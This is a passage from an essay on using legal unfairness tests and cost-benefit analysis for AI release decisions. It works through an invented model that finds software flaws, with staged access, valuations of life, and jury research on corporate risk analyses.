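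They then had to decide how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap. For disparate impact, they capped the loss of accuracy, at 2 percent in the most lenient version. For unfairness, they set how much a model had to narrow the gap for every point of accuracy it lost, from one point in the most lenient version to four in the strictest.

The accuracy cap and the exchange rates often accepted different models. In the German data, some models almost eliminated the gap but were about 4.5 percent less accurate, so they exceeded the cap on lost accuracy but passed under an exchange rate. In the census data, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 percent and lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy. A lenient cap allowed it, but none of the exchange rates did. In the mortgage data, one model was more accurate than the lender's existing model and also had a smaller gap. This shows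 that improving both is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately started from an existing model with room for improvement.

Gillis and colleagues did not try to measure whether applicants could avoid the harm, and they counted accuracy as the only benefit. This is awkward because accuracy mainly helps the lender, whereas Section 5(n) counts benefits to consumers or competition. They don't claim their interpretation of the law is correct. Their results show how much the outcome depends on the exchange rate between harm and benefit, which no regulator has set. A developer also has to choose a rate when weighing stolen money against saved time, or deaths against convenience.

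### The eight steps

| Step | What the developer does | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the practice | Names the capability, who gets it and with which safeguards | Implicitly; the Act does not define "practice" |
| 2. List the groups harmed | Includes users and strangers | Yes for consumers; counting anyone else goes further |
| 3. Estimate the injury | Multiplies probability by size, including for unlikely harms | Only in part; the law covers actual or likely injury and needs no dollar figure |
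| 4. Ask what each group could avoid | Sets aside losses people could prevent or undo at reasonable cost | Yes |
| 5. Value the benefits | Counts gains to consumers and competition | Yes, though not in dollars |
| 6. Compare every option | Chooses the one with the largest net benefit | No |
| 7. Record uncertainty | Gives ranges and the figures that would change the decision | No |
| 8. Set conditions for reversal | Writes down what would widen or narrow access | No |

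### A model that finds software flaws

This example and its figures are invented. A developer is considering a general release, with filters, of a new model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The developer defines the practice to be tested as letting anyone with an account use the hosted model to search for flaws, while filters refuse requests for working attacks. "Releasing the model" would be too broad a definition because it would count the benefits of the model's help with spreadsheets and translation, which the developer could offer without letting users search for flaws.

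The users are mostly programmers and security firms. The people at risk include owners of home computers, small businesses, and hospitals and their patients, many of whom will never use the model. Past lawsuits can help a developer check such a list for gaps. In *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Atkinson and Morrison (2024) tallied the claims in 29 suits against generative AI companies. The seven most common included copyright infringement, negligence and unfair competition. But they warn that a frequent claim isn't necessarily a strong one. Also, people endangered by a new capability may not have sued anyone yet.

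To estimate the injury, the developer counts only attacks that would not have happened without the release. If it expects 3,400 extra break-ins a year at small businesses, costing $50,000 each, the expected loss to those businesses is $170 million. Adding expected losses of $150 million for home computer owners and $100 million for hospitals and patients brings the total to $420 million.

Counting deaths in the same calculation as stolen money requires putting a dollar value on them. The FTC's commissioners declined to do this in the tractor case, but other agencies do it routinely, using the "value of a statistical life", which economists work out from the extra pay people accept for small risks. If workers earn an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for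 Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports that the US Department of Transportation used the $9.1 million figure to judge safety rules. The figure has since risen. At $9.1 million each, ten expected deaths among hospital patients account for $91 million of the $100 million in the example.

Setting too low a value on a life can reverse the result of a cost-benefit comparison. A 1973 memorandum for General Motors valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000, which made preventing such fires worth about $2.20 per new car. Lawyers for people burned in a later crash said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, more than that benefit. Using $7 million per life, a typical figure among economists around the time of the trial, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car, well above the cost of moving the tank.

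An average figure may still be too low for people who never agreed to the risk. Workers with a strong fear of injury can avoid dangerous jobs, but hospital patients can't choose which software their hospital runs. Viscusi also describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that lowered their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers offered a version that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it at any discount. He still thinks the average is usually the right figure, but he mentions estimates of $20 million or more for some people, which a developer can use as a check.

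The developer now asks how much of its loss each group could avoid. Most home computers install updates automatically within days, so their owners could avoid $120 million of their $150 million loss at almost no cost. Small businesses, hospitals and patients have no affordable way to protect themselves in time, which leaves $300 million of unavoidable injury. The developer should still record the other $120 million, because it would count under negligence law and because people don't always take easy precautions.

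The benefits are that programmers save time and software makers repair flaws before criminals find them. The developer's revenue does not count, because it is money that customers have given up. If a customer pays $1,000 for a service worth $1,500 to her, she gains $500. The developer should also subtract the gain she could have got from an existing tool. After these deductions, the benefit is $900 million a year.

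### Comparing the options

The developer repeats the estimates for every option, in millions of dollars a year:

| Option | Benefit | Unavoidable injury | Net benefit | Extra benefit over the row above | Extra injury over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Vetted access | 400 | 20 | 380 | 400 | 20 |
| General release with filters | 900 | 300 | 600 | 500 | 280 |
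| General release without filters | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 100 | 500 |

No option does more harm than good, so all of them pass a simple weighing. A developer could use that weighing to justify releasing the model without filters, which has a net benefit of $200 million. But leaving out the filters adds $500 million of injury and only $100 million of benefit, so the FTC would have a good case against that release if it defined the practice as leaving out the filters. On these figures, general release with filters is the best choice because it has the largest net benefit.

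These are best guesses, so the developer should also record how wrong they could be before the decision changed. Filtered release remains better than vetted access unless its injury exceeds $520 million or its benefit falls below $680 million. An estimate of injury could easily be that far off when nobody has released such a capability before. Valuing a life at $20 million would raise the injury from $300 million to $409 million, which wouldn't change the choice. The decision to keep the filters is much more secure, because the extra benefit of dropping them would have to be five times the estimate to reverse it.

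### When one number decides

Now add a small chance that general release, even with filters, leads to a disaster costing $1 trillion, such as an attack that shuts down banks and power stations for weeks. Assume that vetted access carries no such risk. If *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, the net benefit of filtered release in millions of dollars is

600 − 1,000,000 × p

The net benefit of vetted access is still 380 million, so vetted access becomes the better option once *p* exceeds 220 million divided by 1 trillion, or 0.022 percent (about one chance in 4,500 each year). Above 0.06 percent, or about one in 1,700, filtered release fails the test because its expected injury exceeds its benefit.

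Nobody can measure such a probability well, and even a careful step-by-step estimate might easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the developer's best estimate is 0.02 percent, the true figure could be between 0.002 and 0.2 percent. At the low end, the expected loss is $20 million a year, and filtered release is clearly better. At the high end, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, more than three times the $600 million expected gain from filtered release. The cost of the disaster is also a guess. If it were $100 billion, the first threshold would rise to 0.22 percent.

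The decision therefore depends less on the careful estimates of break-ins and repairs than on a single figure, which two honest analysts could estimate differently enough to reach opposite decisions about release. A fixed limit on risk wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer would have to compare the limit with the same poor estimate.

By this calculation, choosing vetted access gives up $220 million a year if the disaster is impossible. The board can think of this loss as an insurance premium, although users who lose access bear much of it.

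The developer can also use the calculation to find a better option than those it first considered. For example, it might add a filter that blocks all work on software used by banks and power stations. If this filter reduced the annual benefit by $10 million and the risk of disaster by 90 percent, the risk without the filter would have to exceed 0.21 percent before vetted access became the better choice. Adding the filter might help more than spending months refining the estimate.

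### Conditions for changing course

With a hosted model, the developer can start with vetted access and widen it later. Three months of vetted access would lose $55 million in net benefit, a quarter of the yearly $220 million. During those months, the developer would see how customers use the model, and hospital equipment makers would have time to repair the flaws the model finds.

The conditions for moving on should be precise enough that two engineers would agree on whether the developer had met them. For example, it might open filtered access once two things have happened:

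- Twenty outside experts, with forty hours each, have failed to get a working attack past the filters.
- Makers of hospital equipment have issued repairs for 90 percent of the serious flaws reported to them.

The developer might return to vetted access within a day of confirming three break-ins in a month by people who had bypassed its filters. A named executive should have the power to do this without waiting for a meeting. The developer should also set a date for reviewing any restriction, or honest users could stay shut out long after the flaws are fixed.

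A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, so before publishing them it should check whether release would still be the best option if the injury were at the top of the estimated range.

### Can a developer do this honestly?

The people making these estimates work for a company that earns money from the release. They can get the answer their employer wants without lying, by choosing the higher of two plausible benefit estimates, the lower of two plausible risk estimates, and a definition of the practice that makes both look reasonable.

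Benefits are especially easy to inflate. If the true benefit of filtered release were $650 million rather than $900 million, vetted access would be better by $30 million. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice the mistake, because customers who gain less than the developer predicted have no reason to report it. The developer can reduce this problem by having staff outside sales estimate the benefits, and by comparing each forecast with what happened six months later. If its last few forecasts were 40 percent too high, it should reduce the next one.

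The burden of proof is another safeguard. As in drug law, whoever wants the wider release should have to show that its extra benefit exceeds its extra injury. In the example, the extra $500 million would have to outweigh $280 million of ordinary injury plus the added risk of disaster. If the evidence is too weak to show this, the developer stays with vetted access.

Outside reviewers can catch errors that the company has no incentive to find. They need the original test results and enough time to redo the calculation before the company announces a launch date. They should be free to publish their disagreements, and their fee should not depend on their conclusion. The White House accord already calls for independent auditors, who could do this work.

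Outside reviewers depend on the company for much of their information and cannot measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster any better than its staff can. But they can notice when an estimate is suspiciously convenient, such as a disaster probability of 0.02 percent when the decision would change at 0.022 percent.

### What if a rival has already released?

A rival's release reduces both the benefit and the injury that a developer's own release would add. If the rival's model already does four-fifths of what the new one would do, the developer can argue that its release adds only a fifth of the injury. It also adds only a fifth of the benefit, because customers can use the rival's model too. Filtered release would then add $180 million of benefit and $60 million of injury. Because every figure shrinks in the same proportion, the options keep the same ranking, so the rival's release is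 no reason to weaken the safeguards.

The argument is stronger when the rival's product reduces the injury a release would add more than it reduces the benefit. Criminals need only one capable model and will prefer one without filters, while security firms may gain from having several. A filtered release could then add useful competition and hardly any crime. The developer should have to support this with evidence about the rival's actual product.

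Competition also puts pressure on the timetable. A company that has told investors to expect a launch next week will find it hard to accept an estimate that favours waiting. It should therefore decide what value to assign to a life, which tests to require and what conditions a release must meet before it sets a release date.

### Can the analysis be used against its authors?

A written calculation may become evidence in court. If a hospital patient died after an attack, her family's lawyer could show a jury that the developer had expected ten deaths and released the model anyway. The FTC cannot seek punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating its victims, but families can ask for them in private suits.

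This has happened to car companies. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The memorandum that valued a life at $200,000 was central to the trial. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, describes a similar case against Chrysler. The company had decided against a new door latch that would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. After a six-year-old boy died, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later overturned.

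Those cases don't show whether juries objected to the analysis or to the dangerous designs. Viscusi tried to separate the two in an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 a car, to change an electrical system. The company had kept the old design, and courts had awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard legal instructions, then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. Versions of the story differed in whether the company had weighed costs against lives and what value it had put on a life.

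A follow-up with 206 people, which Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported together with a second experiment on jury instructions, tested two more versions. The results from both samples were:

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
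| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the government then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company never used (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of safety improvements that similar studies had produced (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method fared worst. Viscusi suggests that participants treated $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously. The redesign cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed at the government's old figure, but a company using the newer figure of $9.1 million would have found that it should fix the cars.

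In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi also found that mock jurors made especially large errors about unlikely accidents with very large losses, the kind of risk a frontier developer most needs to write about. Judges did better in that study.

How far these results apply to real trials is disputed. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised a body of mock-jury research that included Viscusi's work. Exxon had largely funded that research while fighting a huge punitive award against it. Participants in several of the experiments read very short summaries that mostly favoured the injured person. In one, only two of thirteen sentences gave the company's side. Real jurors hear from both sides and usually discuss the case before they decide. Vidmar also reports that Florida's state courts averaged only about 23 punitive awards a year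 from 1989 to 1998, and that just over 7 percent of them, fewer than two a year, involved defective products.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted the pattern in Viscusi's first experiment but questioned Viscusi's suggestion that it came from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Every participant knew about the accident, so the experiment couldn't show whether that knowledge had changed their view of the risk. MacCoun thought the result might instead reflect a real conflict of values. Many people think it is worse to expect deaths and accept them for money than never to have thought about them. If he is right, a better explanation of cost-benefit analysis will persuade only some jurors.

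Still, a developer would be unwise to respond by writing nothing down. In the experiment, 85 percent of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. General Motors staff later learned to avoid the word "defect" and agreed to safety proposals that nobody meant to carry out. Viscusi found no sign that the company had analysed the risk of a faulty ignition switch that it linked to at least thirteen deaths. He thinks earlier verdicts probably discouraged such studies, which is plausible but hard to prove. General Motors was nonetheless fined $35 million and had to recall millions of cars.

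### A safe harbour, or publication?

Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies that analyse risk properly. If a company used the government's method and value of life, it could show the analysis to a jury in its defence, but the injured person's lawyers could not introduce it against the company. The company would lose this protection if it had left out a safety measure that the analysis favoured. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval, and an approved design could be a defence against a negligence claim.

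This would be harder to arrange for AI. The government has estimated the effects of car parts for decades, but it has no standard method for estimating how many break-ins a model will cause. Without one, a safe harbour could protect a company that had overstated its model's benefits, and hide the evidence from the people the company injured. Any protection should therefore depend on outside review before the release and not cover a company that withheld test results from its reviewers.

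Without waiting for a new law, developers can publish the options they considered, the range for each estimate, the value they put on a life, and the conditions for changing course, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Readers could then challenge a weak estimate before anyone relied on it. Jurors could also see which safeguards the company adopted because of the analysis. In Viscusi's follow-up, that kind of context brought the median award back to $1 million, but he did not test whether publishing an analysis in advance makes jurors more forgiving. A company that published a favourable estimate while hiding a worse one could also face a claim for deception.
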